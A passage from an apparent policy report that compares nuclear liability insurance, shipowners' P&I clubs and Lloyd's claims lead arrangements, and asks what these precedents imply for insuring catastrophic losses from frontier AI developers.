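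Either amount is tiny for a power station. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $40,000 an hour, so the full surcharge equals less than three hours of sales. The whole annual premium equals little more than a day's sales. A utility is very unlikely to repair a safety system mainly to save this money.

The sample policy gives ANI a much stronger tool. ANI's representative can ask the operator to correct, without delay, any condition that seems unduly dangerous. If the operator doesn't, the insurers can suspend the cover by notifying the operator and the NRC, and the suspension starts at midnight on the NRC's next business day. The NRC can then suspend or revoke the licence of an operator without adequate cover. The insurers can threaten a shutdown in this way only because the government requires the insurance. Each day of shutdown would cost the reactor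 in this example $960,000 in sales.

Few people see the results of an ANI inspection. The operator gets the report and recommendations, and ANI uses the findings to set terms on behalf of its members and reinsurers. ANI also keeps in touch with the NRC to avoid duplicating work, and must notify it before suspending cover. None of these steps makes the report public, so residents near a plant can't use it to judge the plant's safety.

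### What ANI paid after Three Mile Island

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is the only serious American accident to have tested ANI's claims handling. By then, ANI's predecessors had built up $140m of cover for the site. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance staff were ready and advanced living expenses to the evacuated families. They asked the families to return any money they didn't spend, and got back several thousand dollars.

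The insurers also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action by residents over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the insurers' total payments at about $71m, including legal costs. This was about half the available insurance, so the other operators never had to contribute.

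The case is good evidence that a pool can pay quickly when one staff acts for all the members and doesn't have to consult dozens of insurers about each family's hotel bill. But these early payments were small, and nobody doubted that the accident was a nuclear one. The case doesn't show how the members would behave if ANI's staff approved a $500m claim that some members thought the policy excluded.

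The pool also survived. In the same year insurers raised the maximum cover from $140m to $160m, and prices rose only modestly. Litigation changed more, with personal injury lawsuits multiplying after 1979. ANI found no relationship between the amount of radiation in a case and the cost of defending it. Ten class actions alone cost nearly $291m to handle. Legal costs come out of the same limit as compensation, so a long defence can leave less money for victims.

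### NEIL, INPO and the cost of a bad evaluation

The accident at Three Mile Island also left a damaged reactor that the operator had to make safe and clean up. The NRC worried that another operator might be unable to afford this work, so it began requiring insurance for it. The minimum is now $1.06bn per site. NEIL is currently the only insurer that provides this cover. ANI also sold property insurance to American plants but left that business in the late 1990s.

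NEIL's members are also its customers, so they ultimately pay for its losses. Utilities warn shareholders in their annual reports that NEIL can charge members a retrospective premium if a large loss exhausts its funds. If NEIL had no reserves or reinsurance and split a $1.06bn clean-up equally among 95 reactors, the share would be about $11m per reactor. In practice, reinsurers would pay part of the bill, and these include members of ANI, who reinsure some of NEIL's property risks. NEIL in turn reinsures part of ANI's liability cover, so each organisation has a financial stake in the other's judgement.

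NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes INPO as the industry's self-regulator. INPO's inspectors look at how people run the plant and report their findings first to the plant's managers.

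Trout recounts a case, from Joseph Rees's 1996 history of INPO, in which managers at one company repeatedly ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO's usual secrecy helped, because threatening to tell the board or the regulator has little effect if they have already read the report.

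A bad evaluation can cost an operator money in several ways. The most direct is fixing the problem, which may require new equipment, more staff and a longer maintenance shutdown. According to industry accounts, plants with good evaluations also pay NEIL less, but there seems to be no public formula linking evaluations to premiums. The largest potential cost comes from losing INPO membership, because the operator would no longer meet NEIL's condition for cover and would have to satisfy the NRC's $1.06bn requirement another way. No other insurer currently offers the cover, so an operator facing that loss would probably do what INPO wanted.

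| Body | What it can do about a badly run plant | Why the operator cares |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Suspend or revoke the licence | The plant cannot run without one |
| ANI | Add a surcharge or suspend liability cover | The NRC requires the cover |
| NEIL | Insist on INPO membership | The NRC requires on-site insurance, and only NEIL provides it |
| INPO | Warn the managers, then the board and the NRC | Executives can lose their jobs, and the operator needs NEIL's cover |

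The entries in the last column depend heavily on the NRC. Without a regulator that could close a plant, ANI and NEIL would still have contracts with the operators, but their threats would be much weaker.

### Did the insurance make plants safer?

Supporters of AI insurance often cite nuclear power as a success. Trout calls it a successful precedent and expects insurers of similar catastrophic risks to inspect, fund research, advise their customers and lobby for stricter rules. ANI does inspect and advise, but it is hard to tell whether this has prevented accidents.

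In the 2025 article, Trout says supporters would have to show that insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, even after allowing for moral hazard. For nuclear power, the ideal study would compare insured plants with similar uninsured plants under the same regulator. No such comparison exists, because every large American reactor must carry insurance and hold an NRC licence, and NEIL's members must belong to INPO. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, instead examines the effect on safety through the history of the Price-Anderson Act and its renewals. Even with a record of what insurers did, it is hard to tell what would have happened without them.

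Insurers had been covering reactors for more than twenty years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. INPO and the requirement for on-site insurance came afterwards. This order of events is some evidence that insurance and liability had not made operators careful enough, since the industry would otherwise have had less need of a new inspection body in 1979. But one accident is weak evidence, and there might have been more without the insurers.

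The regulator may also deserve credit. Arceneaux and colleagues cite an NRC programme that tracks events which could have led to serious accidents. Over ten years, these events became less frequent in some categories and stayed flat in others, which the NRC's evaluation took as a sign that its oversight was working. But ANI and INPO were inspecting the same plants in the same years, so any of the three organisations could explain the trend. ANI's prices also depend partly on a plant's record with the regulator. When a plant pays ANI slightly more because of NRC violations, some of the influence attributed to the insurer is really the NRC's.

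INPO has the best specific evidence of influence, since the dismissed executives show that it could change who ran a company. Trout finds that commentators consider INPO very effective, and attributes its success to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. Insurance explains only part of that success. NEIL's membership rule stops an operator from leaving INPO when it dislikes an evaluation, and the retrospective premium gives every operator a financial reason to want the others inspected. Utilities might have supported INPO anyway, because another accident could have turned the public against all of them.

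The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability may also have made operators less careful. Trout answers that bankruptcy limits a company's liability anyway, so a cap well above what the company owns, combined with compulsory insurance, still makes more money available than unlimited liability would. This is right about compensation for victims but less convincing about how careful operators are, because the operator at fault pays only its equal share of the retrospective premium.

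On this evidence, ANI's prices probably did little to improve safety. The insurers most likely helped through their engineers' advice, their power to suspend cover and NEIL's rule on INPO membership. They worked alongside a regulator that could close the plant, and nobody has measured how much each of these contributed to the improvement.

### What frontier AI lacks

Most American reactors follow one of two basic designs, and a plant that ANI's engineers inspect this year will be much the same next year. Frontier developers replace their models far more often than operators replace reactors, and a model's behaviour can also change when the developer gives it new tools or alters its safeguards. An inspection report on an AI model could therefore be out of date before the underwriter finishes pricing the policy.

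Engineers also agree on what makes a reactor more or less dangerous. A larger reactor contains more radioactive material, a containment structure limits how much escapes in an accident, and a nearby city means more people could be exposed. Underwriters can check all of this on plans and maps. The size of an AI model is a much weaker guide to the harm it might do, and the people it could harm may live anywhere. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, but there is no agreed way to turn their results into the probability of a $2bn loss.

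ANI can compare each reactor with more than ninety others, so even without data on catastrophes it can see that one plant has more equipment failures or unplanned releases than most. An underwriter for a pool of five AI developers could compare each developer with only four others, all using different technology and recording incidents in their own way. The developers would also have to share those records with the pool, even though they compete with one another far more fiercely than the regional utilities that founded INPO did.

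The Price-Anderson Act sets in advance whose insurance pays for a nuclear accident, caps total liability and sends the lawsuits to federal court. American law does none of this for AI. A pool could write its own definition of an AI catastrophe, but its contracts couldn't stop victims from suing the developer's customers or make every other insurer exclude the same losses.

The NRC would be the hardest part of the nuclear system to replace. No American regulator licenses frontier models, so a developer that loses its insurance can keep operating. Dividing the nuclear operators' $15bn among five developers would mean charging each a retrospective premium of $3bn, which the richest could afford. But if one refused to pay after a competitor's accident, the pool would have to sue for the money, whereas the NRC could threaten to revoke a nuclear operator's licence.

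## Shipowners' liability clubs: one club settles and the others contribute

For more than 150 years, shipowners have paid for one another's accidents through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, even though no regulator licenses the world's shipowners as the NRC licenses reactor operators. A P&I club is a mutual, like the reactor operators' NEIL, but it covers shipowners' liabilities to others, such as injured sailors, cargo owners and governments whose beaches are polluted by oil.

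*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) dates the first club to 1855, soon after a British law exposed shipowners to claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. According to *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a guide from Gard, the largest club, the Westenhope sank in 1870 after leaving its agreed route, and its owners had to pay for all the cargo despite the exemptions in their contracts. Shipowners founded the first club for cargo claims in 1874.

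Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. They compete for members, but as the International Group they share large claims under a contract called the Pooling Agreement.

### Who pays for a large claim

The UK P&I Club (2025) gives these layers for the 2026 policy year, which began on 20 February:

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10m | The club that insured the ship |
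| $10m to $100m | All 12 clubs |
| $100m to $2.35bn | Mostly commercial reinsurers |
| $2.35bn to $3.35bn | Reinsurers, under a separate policy for very large claims |
| Above $3.35bn | All 12 clubs, which can charge their shipowners extra |

An overspill is a claim that exceeds the clubs' main reinsurance, and an overspill call is the resulting extra charge to shipowners. *The Pooling Agreement*, a summary by the insurance broker Marsh, puts the theoretical maximum overspill at $8.9bn, a figure that dates from when the reinsurance stopped at $3.1bn. Oil pollution is an exception, with cover capped at $1bn.

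The clubs also own a captive insurer in Bermuda called Hydra. It reinsures the shared layer above $30m and keeps up to about $104m a year of the losses in the lowest reinsurance layer. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs, each club has a separate account in Hydra, so one club's assets can't be used to pay another's debts.

### What the other clubs can contest

The club that insured the ship hires the lawyers, negotiates with the victims and settles. It then collects the other clubs' contributions. The Pooling Agreement defines which risks the clubs can pool and how they share them, so a club has a clear argument against contributing if the loss falls outside the pool. Its argument is probably much weaker if it thinks the first club paid too much on a valid claim.

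It can be unclear which losses the clubs share. In 2024 they excluded some losses that a shipowner suffers only because it gave up its right to recover money from somebody else. Shipowners' Club's *Rule Changes 2026* (2026) explains that the clubs then had to clarify among themselves which contracts the exclusion covered. Shipowners' Club copied the exclusion into its own rules. A club that left it out could owe a member money that the other clubs wouldn't help pay.

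The settling club has a fairly weak direct incentive to bargain hard. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) puts that club's share of other clubs' pooled claims at 7.63%. Suppose West settles a claim for $60m that harder bargaining would have cut to $50m. If the same share applies to its own pooled claims, the extra $10m costs West $763,000 and the other clubs about $9.2m. A lead insurer with a small share of a policy has the same problem.

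The clubs correct for this over time. A club's contribution depends on its tonnage (the total size of its ships), its premium income and its loss record, according to Marsh's *An Eye on P&I 5*. West attributes its low share to its good recent record in the pool. If one expensive settlement later raised that share by half a percentage point, then in a year with $300m of pooled losses (roughly the 2025-26 total) West would pay about $1.5m more, which is more than the $763,000. However, the adjustment penalises bad luck as well as careless bargaining.

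### Sharing an owner's record

A second contract, the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023), makes it difficult for a shipowner to hide a bad record by moving to another club. Before quoting a price, the new club must ask the old one for the owner's record, including anything that might materially affect an underwriter's assessment. If the owner refuses consent for this, the new club is not allowed to insure the ship.

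The agreement also limits price competition. If the owner commits by 30 September to moving, the new club may charge any price that isn't unreasonably low. After that date, it generally can't undercut the old club for the coming year unless the old club's price was unreasonably high. The agreement's reasoning is that in a mutual, when one member pays too little, the others have to make up the difference.

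A club that breaks these rules loses most of the benefit of the pool for that ship for two years. If the ship causes a $120m claim in that time, the pool contributes nothing, and the joint reinsurance starts at $150m instead of $100m. The club must pay the whole $120m unless it has bought other reinsurance. Under the usual arrangement, it would have paid $10m plus its share of the next $90m.

A committee of three decides disputes over prices and records, which concern competition between clubs. It does not rule on whether a settlement was too generous. Each side picks a member from a list of people at the clubs, but can't pick its own nominee, and those two choose an independent third. The committee's decision is final. English law governs the agreement, and English courts hear whatever the committee does not. Skuld's *2026 P&I Rules* (2026) provide for arbitration of other disputes and a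 separate expert procedure for overspill claims.

These rules do much to prevent adverse selection without making shipowners show their records to competitors, because the information passes between insurers. A pool of AI developers could copy this by letting its staff, but not the other members, see each developer's incident reports.

### Who checks the ships

Clubs rely on classification societies rather than examining every ship thoroughly themselves. These societies write technical standards for hulls and machinery and check ships against them. Their surveyors inspect a ship during construction, then normally every year, with a much more thorough survey every five years. If the ship meets the standards, the society certifies it as "in class".

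Club rules typically make cover depend on the ship staying in class with a classification society that the club accepts. The owner must also report damage to the society, carry out the repairs it requires and let the club see its records. Governments also inspect ships registered with them or visiting their ports, and the club can send its own surveyor. Shipowners' Club's *Club Rules 2026* (2026), for example, include a rule on ship surveys and management audits.

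Suppose a surveyor finds a badly corroded hull plate and gives the owner three months to replace it. The owner does nothing, so the society suspends the certificate. Under typical rules the club can then refuse claims that arise before the owner fixes the problem, although its board may choose to pay. Customers, lenders and port authorities may also refuse to deal with an uncertified ship, so losing the certificate can hurt the owner long before any accident.

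The shipowner pays the classification society and can switch to another, so a strict society risks losing customers. The clubs limit this conflict of interest by accepting only societies they trust. A society that certified every ship regardless of its condition would soon lose most of its business, because its certificate would no longer get a ship insured.

### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

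On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Singapore's port authority, which registers the ship, said afterwards that the Dali's certificates had been valid.

American investigators traced the first blackout to a single loose wire. According to CBS News' *Maryland finalizes $2.25 billion settlement with owners, operators of ship*, they found that the crew had not used a thermal scanner that could have detected it. Prosecutors allege that the operator ran the ship with an unsuitable fuel pump, which kept the ship from regaining power in time. The shipbuilder alleges that the operator switched to this pump from automatic ones after delivery. If so, the operator removed a protection that the ship's designers relied on. A periodic inspection can easily miss both a loose wire and a change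 the owner doesn't report.

The insurers have now reserved just over $2.8bn for the claim. The accident fell in the 2024 policy year, when the reinsurance limits were lower than in 2026:

| Layer in 2024 | Share of a $2.8bn claim |
|---|---|
| The Dali's own club, first $10m | $10m |
| All the clubs, next $90m | $90m |
| Main reinsurance, next $2bn | $2bn |
| Overspill reinsurance, next $1bn | $700m, with $300m left |

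The largest payment is Maryland's $2.25bn settlement with the ship's owner and operator, which the state announced in May 2026. The two companies had already settled federal clean-up claims for $102m. The bridge's insurer, which had paid Maryland $350m, also settled for $350m. The ship's companies probably paid the insurer, because it was trying to recover money, although The Maritime Executive's *Maryland Reaches Settlement in Principle with Owner/Operator of Dali* (2026) describes the insurer as paying them. If all three amounts are separate costs to the ship's side, they total about $2.7bn.

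The final cost remains uncertain. In August 2026 a judge dismissed most of the claims by the city and county of Baltimore (Round, *Key Bridge collapse*, 2026). The same month a judge dismissed the owner and operator's lawsuit against the shipbuilder, which was one of their chances to recover money. They could still get some money back under the Maryland settlement (WCBM, *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement*, 2026). In September Gallagher, another broker, said it expected the loss to exceed $2.8bn (*P&I Mid-Year Review 2026*, 2026).

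The decision to settle mattered far more to the reinsurers than to the club that insured the Dali. The ship's owner and operator had asked the court to cap their liability at $43.7m under an 1851 law, and they settled with Maryland weeks before the trial on that question. If the cap had applied to every claim, the reinsurers would have paid nothing. Assuming it had an 8% share of the pool, the Dali's club would have paid about $13m with the cap and about $17m without it.

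Losing at trial could have been worse for the clubs than settling. Estimates of the total damage exceed $5bn, according to gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case*, and the clubs would have had to share anything above $3.1bn. The clubs pay the bottom and top layers of a claim and reinsurers pay the middle, so a settlement in the middle protects the clubs largely at the reinsurers' expense. Nothing suggests that the clubs settled for this reason, and $2.25bn may well have been a sensible settlement for everybody, but a reinsurer would have good reason to examine the decision.

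One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180m of the overspill cover. Rosanes (2026), in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, reports that the clubs temporarily paid it themselves and that the reinsurer later agreed to cover it. If the clubs hadn't been able to pay, they would have had to charge shipowners the first overspill call in the group's history. The clubs had $6.8bn of free reserves between them, so they could settle the dispute without making the victims wait. A new AI pool would have few reserves, so its victims might have to wait.

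### Afroze's pools for AI

Afroze proposes compulsory AI pools modelled on the clubs, starting with one each for finance, healthcare and human resources. They would cover companies that sell or use AI systems in those sectors, so this isn't a plan for a pool of frontier developers. For example, an employer would have to join if it used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each pool's members would elect a board to set safety requirements and contribution formulas, and a professional management company would assess members and handle claims. Careful members would pay less, and a pool could suspend cover for careless ones.

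A victim would claim from the pool without having to prove fault. The pool could then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules. Shipping clubs, by contrast, exist largely to cover their members' negligence. Recovering the money would reduce moral hazard, but members would be buying much less insurance if they might have to repay the pool after their own mistakes. The pool's staff would also need to prove the mistake, possibly against a member whose representative sits on the board that supervises them.

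Each pool would pay the first $50m of each of its own claims, all the pools would share the next $450m, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Split equally, the shared layer comes to $150m for each of three pools, compared with $7.5m for each of the 12 shipping clubs, which share a $90m layer. Sharing also fails if one faulty model causes a $500m claim in every sector at once, because each pool would pay its own $50m plus a third of three $450m layers, the same $500m it would have paid alone.

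Afroze's proposal would need new laws to make membership compulsory and to protect the pools from competition law. Afroze says the P&I clubs have long had such protection. However, the European Commission exempted the clubs' agreement for only ten years at a time, in 1985 and 1999, and later investigated it until 2012. Frontier developers that agreed on prices and safety standards could expect at least as much scrutiny.

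A pool of frontier developers would face a harder problem because it would have only its five members to compare, whereas each shipowners' club has many ships. The small membership wouldn't by itself prevent pooling, since the International Group pools claims among only 12 clubs.

Adjusting contributions for past losses would then work very slowly. A developer with a 3% chance of a catastrophe every year has a 54% chance of going 20 years without one, while a much safer developer, with a 0.1% annual chance, has a 98% chance. After two decades both would probably have clean records and pay the same. Smaller incidents would provide more data, but nobody knows how well they predict catastrophes.

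Even the clubs' long record is a poor guide to their largest losses. Before the Dali, the most expensive marine insurance loss was the 2012 grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, at about $1.6bn, according to Howden Re's *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*. Insurers first reserved $1.5bn for the Dali and later added $1.3bn. Another claim, for a container ship that burned and sank off Sri Lanka in 2021, could exceed $3.1bn, according to Marsh's *Loss of the X-Press Pearl*.

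For most marine risks, reinsurers cover any number of large claims a year. They limit their cover for malicious cyber attacks, which are the marine risk most like AI and could disable many ships at once. For these attacks, they pay at most $1.6bn a year for the parts of claims above $750m, and the clubs share any shortfall. A frontier pool's reinsurers would probably want a similar annual limit, and the developers would have to cover the rest themselves.

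The pool would also need a substitute for classification societies. An auditor could inspect the developers and charge them fees, as a society does with shipowners. But the societies have detailed standards and can learn where those standards fail from thousands of ships. Losing one customer would also hurt an AI auditor with five customers more than it hurts a society.

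## Lloyd's of London: when a lead insurer's claims decision binds the others

The 12 shipping clubs share claims with the same partners every year, so a club that settles badly can expect consequences later. At Lloyd's of London, the partners can change with every policy. Investors in this marketplace supply money through groups called syndicates, and a company called a managing agent runs each one. Several syndicates usually insure a large risk together.

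When several syndicates share a policy, one or two of them decide claims for the rest so that the customer doesn't have to negotiate with each one. The current rules, the Claims Lead Arrangements, replaced the Lloyd's Claims Scheme in June 2023. Lloyd's (2023) makes them compulsory for most claims on policies that two or more syndicates share. A syndicate that takes 5% of such a policy therefore accepts, before any loss, that another syndicate will decide whether it pays.

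### One claim from start to finish

Suppose that a company sells appointment software to hospitals. A faulty update deletes records, and a group of hospitals sues the company for £3m. Six invented insurers share the company's liability policy:

| Insurer | Share | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, a Lloyd's syndicate | 25% | Lead |
| B, a Lloyd's syndicate | 20% | Second syndicate |
| C, a Lloyd's syndicate | 15% | Follower |
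| D and E, Lloyd's syndicates | 10% each | Followers |
| F, an insurance company outside Lloyd's | 20% | Decides its own share |

The slip, the document on which the insurers sign for their shares, normally names the lead and the second syndicate. The software company's broker sends the claim to A, which must acknowledge it and notify the other syndicates. A then classes the claim as standard or complex. A decides a standard claim alone, but needs B's agreement on a complex one.

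The class depends mainly on how much the customer is claiming from all the Lloyd's syndicates together. Guidance from Lloyd's (2023) gives these thresholds:

| Type of insurance | Claim on the Lloyd's syndicates that makes it complex |
|---|---|
| Liability, which covers lawsuits against the customer | £1m |
| First-party, which covers the customer's own losses | £2m |
| Reinsurance of a whole group of policies for losses above a set amount | £5m |

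The syndicates hold 80% of the policy, so their share of the £3m is £2.4m and the claim is complex. If the hospitals had sued for £1.2m, the syndicates' share would have been £960,000 and A could have decided alone. A has to classify the claim by the amount the hospitals claim, or probably will claim, even if it expects to pay much less. Lloyd's classes cyber policies as first-party even when they also cover lawsuits, so the same software failure could need a second opinion at £1m under one policy and £2m under another.

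Three other circumstances make a claim complex whatever its size. The customer may be in a dispute with the insurers, or likely to start one. Somebody may be demanding money from the insurers beyond what the policy promises, such as punitive damages. Or a regulator may be investigating how the insurers behaved. A can therefore approve a £200,000 claim by itself, but B has to be involved if A refuses the claim and the customer contests the refusal.

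A and B must keep reviewing whether B's involvement adds anything, and if they agree that it doesn't, A handles the claim alone. In a summary, Lloyd's (2024) expects "very few claims" to remain complex throughout. The thresholds therefore guarantee that a second syndicate looks at a large claim, but not that it is still involved when A agrees the payment.

A chooses the lawyers and technical experts. On a complex claim, B can object to A's choice, but A makes the final decision, and the experts send their reports to both. Suppose A and B accept the experts' advice and settle for £2m. A then owes £500,000, B £400,000, C £300,000, and D and E £200,000 each. The Lloyd's rules don't apply to F, so F decides for itself whether to pay the remaining £400,000. If F refuses, the software company has to pursue F separately.

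### The single claims clause

The insurers could have avoided this problem with F, but only for a small claim. Since February 2018, insurers inside and outside Lloyd's have been able to add a clause, known as a single claims agreement party arrangement, that gives one of them sole authority over claims. Lloyd's' *Single claims agreement party* describes the arrangement as optional and limits it to simple claims of up to £250,000. That limit applies to the whole claim, not just the syndicates' share.

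The broker and the insurers have to agree to the clause when they arrange the policy. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that every insurer must also be covering the risk on the same terms, apart from its premium and the broker's commission. Otherwise the lead might approve a claim that its own terms cover but another insurer's exclude. According to *SCAP*, a bulletin from the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for managing agents, the clause covers any claim that the lead assesses at £250,000 or less.

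If the hospitals had claimed £200,000 and the policy contained this clause, A could have bound all five other insurers, including F. The clause does not apply to a £3m claim, so A and B decide for the syndicates and F decides for itself.

Insurers that don't have to delegate have therefore agreed on a standard clause only for claims where a mistake would cost them little. Under that clause, A's decision could cost F at most £50,000, which is probably less than F would spend on lawyers to check a disputed claim. The compulsory rules for syndicates have no upper limit, so A and B could bind C, D and E to a £500m payment by the same procedure as a £2m one.

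### What followers can find out and contest

The followers see less of the claim than A and B do. A must tell them how much money it recommends setting aside and whether anyone has started legal proceedings. On a complex claim, A must also make the experts' reports available to them. On a standard claim, the reports go only to A, but followers can ask for any further information they reasonably need.

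A also attaches warning codes to certain claims. The Lloyd's Market Association's best-practice note *Lloyd's Claims Lead Arrangements (CLA)* (2024) lists codes for deaths and serious injuries, class actions and ransom demands, among others. Another code marks a standard claim with a 25% to 50% chance of growing past the threshold for a complex one. These codes help a follower with thousands of claims find the few that need its attention. But A has to notice a problem to flag it, so the codes offer little protection if A has misunderstood the claim.

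A and B need the followers' agreement to make an ex gratia payment, which is one that the insurers don't owe. They also need it to agree a commutation, in which the insurers pay a sum to end their future obligations, or a rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed, unless the policy provides for that step.

The first veto, over ex gratia payments, protects C when A wants to pay a claim that A itself believes isn't covered, perhaps to please a valuable customer. If A and B decide that the policy covers the deleted records, C can't make the settlement ex gratia by disagreeing with them, because C has delegated the decision about whether the insurers owe the money.

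For anything else, an unhappy follower starts by talking to A. Followers who together hold at least half of the Lloyd's share can also force A to call a meeting of all the syndicates. A must also call a meeting if A and B can't resolve a disagreement on a complex claim. In the hospital claim, C, D and E hold 35 of the syndicates' 80 percentage points, or about 44%, so they can't force a meeting. If the claim were standard, B would count as a follower too, and the four would have about 69%, which is enough. At the meeting, the syndicates have to look for a consensus, but they don't take a vote that could overrule A.

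A follower that still wants to decide the claim itself has to ask Lloyd's for a dispensation, an exemption from the rules. It must explain how the exemption would affect the customer and whether it might damage Lloyd's reputation. A follower that only thinks A is paying too much will probably find this difficult.

Followers may have a better argument if A has a conflict of interest. A must act in the best interests of every syndicate it represents, and step aside if it can't. Suppose A also insures the hospitals against losing their records, has already paid them, and would get some of that money back if the software company's insurers settled generously. If A stepped aside, B would take over as lead, and C would probably become the second syndicate.

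If A denies having a conflict, senior staff from the managing agents have 14 days to settle the matter before it goes to board members. After that, Lloyd's can ask a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) for an opinion, but doesn't have to follow it. Conflicts like this could be common in AI insurance, where one insurer may cover both a developer and its customers.

### Two legal explanations for binding a follower

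Lloyd's requires all syndicates to follow A and B. Elsewhere, insurers have to follow the lead only if they have agreed to, and naming a lead doesn't by itself count as agreement. *Lead insurers can bind market to a settlement*, a guide by the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, includes a sample clause under which the lead investigates and negotiates claims but can't settle for another insurer without its written consent. That insurer can't unreasonably refuse.

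When a clause binds the followers, English judges have explained its effect in two ways. One is that the lead acts as the followers' agent, so its agreement counts as theirs. The other is that each follower has promised the customer to pay its share of whatever the lead settles, and the lead represents only itself. A contract to sell a house can work similarly if it sets the price at whatever a named surveyor decides.

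In Roadworks v Charman (1994), the judge held that the slip made the leading underwriter the other underwriters' agent. The slip let the lead agree changes to the terms of the insurance, and made those changes "binding on all Underwriters subscribing hereto". The judge also said that a lead can avoid binding the others by making it plain that it is agreeing to a change only for its own syndicate.

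Twenty years later, the High Court preferred the other explanation in a case about the ship St Efrem. Three Lloyd's syndicates, Catlin, Ark and Brit, insured 50% of the ship. A Greek insurer, Aigaion, covered 30% under a separate policy with somewhat different terms, and nobody insured the remaining 20%. Aigaion's policy contained a follow clause: "Agreed to follow London's Catlin and Brit Syndicate in claims excluding ex-gratia payments."

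In July 2010 the ship ran aground in Brazil and its generator broke down. The syndicates disputed the claim but settled in 2012 for $779,500. The claimants then asked Aigaion for $450,000, 30% of what they called an agreed loss of $1.5m. Aigaion argued that its clause authorised the syndicates only to negotiate for it. Its second argument looked very good, because the settlement agreement stated that it did not bind any other insurer of the ship.

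Aigaion lost on both arguments. In *San Evans Maritime Inc & Ors v Aigaion Insurance Co SA*, the judge, Teare (2014), held that Aigaion had simply promised its customers to follow the syndicates' settlements. The clause didn't mention authority, and Aigaion had no agreement with the syndicates that could have made them its agents. On the second argument, JD Supra's *Insurer must follow the settlements* reports that the court read the settlement as an attempt to leave other insurers out. But Aigaion wasn't a party to the settlement, and the people who signed it hadn't meant to benefit Aigaion, so it couldn't rely on the settlement's wording to escape its promise.

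This is hard to reconcile with Roadworks, where the judge thought that a lead could make its decision binding only on itself by saying so. The syndicates in the St Efrem case did say so, and Aigaion still had to follow them. The difference may be due to the wording of the two clauses, or to Aigaion's separate policy. Colin Biggers & Paisley suggest that a court might decide differently if the lead and the follower had signed the same policy, as they usually do at Lloyd's. The law firm CMS said at the time that it expected an appeal.

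Two other cases show how unsettled the question is:

| Case | The judge's view of the lead | Was it a firm ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks v Charman (1994) | The followers' agent | Yes, on that clause |
| Mander v Commercial Union (1998) | Probably not an agent | No, the judge offered it tentatively |
| Unum v Israel Phoenix (2002) | Agency is "thoroughly arguable" | No |
| The St Efrem (2014) | Not an agent | Yes, on that clause |

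Unum is sometimes cited in favour of agency, but the appeal judge called that argument "thoroughly arguable" without accepting it. The clauses also covered different subjects. Roadworks concerned changes to the policy's terms, Mander concerned new risks that a lead accepted under a standing contract, and the St Efrem clause covered only claims. Teare concluded that each clause's effect depends on its wording, so a pool that wants a particular explanation to apply should write it into its contract.

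### Whether a careless lead has to compensate its followers

The choice between agency and a promise matters most when the lead makes a mistake. Suppose A leads a policy outside Lloyd's and pays a £10m claim without reading an exclusion that clearly applies. C has a 15% share and a follow clause, so the customer asks it for £1.5m. C can try to refuse to pay, or it can pay and try to recover the money from A.

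Followers probably can't refuse a settlement the lead has agreed. In Roar Marine v Bimeh Iran (1998), the follow clause covered changes to the policy, surveys and the settlement of claims. The judge, Mance, rejected the argument that followers had to accept a settlement only if the lead had reached it in a proper and businesslike way, writing that "for better or worse following insurers trust and follow their leader". The followers had accepted the risks of the lead's handling along with the convenience. A lead's carelessness therefore gives followers no defence under a clause like that one.

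This seems harsh on C, but it protects the customer, who doesn't control A's investigation and usually can't see how thorough it was. If A's carelessness released the followers, a customer could agree a settlement in good faith, collect A's share, and then have to defend A's methods in court against every other insurer, so the clause would save no time.

English judges have disagreed for decades about C's claim against A. In The Leegas (1987), one judge called the lead's duty of care towards its followers "manifest". In Roar Marine, Mance thought such a duty was likely but didn't need to decide. In Mander, a third judge thought it unrealistic to expect a lead to take on an agent's obligations, such as avoiding every conflict of interest. Teare noted the disagreement but didn't resolve it, because nobody in his case was suing the lead. Insurance Law Monthly's *Settlements* finds surprisingly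 little authority on how these clauses work between co-insurers, and treats the duty of care as an open question.

An agent owes its principal both loyalty and care. That is a lot to ask of a lead insurer, which has its own money in the claim and its own relationship with the customer, and which the followers may pay little or nothing for the work. But a lead that owed the followers nothing could be careless with their money. A sensible compromise would be for the lead to owe a duty of reasonable care without an agent's other obligations, and Lloyd's has adopted something close to this.

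The Lloyd's rules require A and B to use the care of a reasonably competent managing agent when they decide claims for others. For claims made since 2024, the rules also limit what all the followers together can recover from a managing agent to £5m for one claim and £10m for a year's claims. Before that, the limit for a single claim was £2m.

These limits hardly matter in the hospital case, because C, D and E would pay only £700,000 between them, but they matter a great deal in a catastrophe. If A and B carelessly approved an invalid £100m claim, the three followers would pay £35m. They could recover at most £5m from A, and the rules appear to allow the same again from B, so they would still lose at least £25m. The limits encourage insurers to act as lead, since few would accept unlimited liability for other insurers' losses. But the followers can recover a smaller share of their loss as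 the claim gets bigger.

Suing the lead is also slow. Senior staff and then board members must try to settle the dispute, which can take five weeks, and mediation comes next. After that, a follower can start an arbitration only if its board has concluded that the lead failed to take reasonable care and that this had serious consequences for the follower's syndicate.

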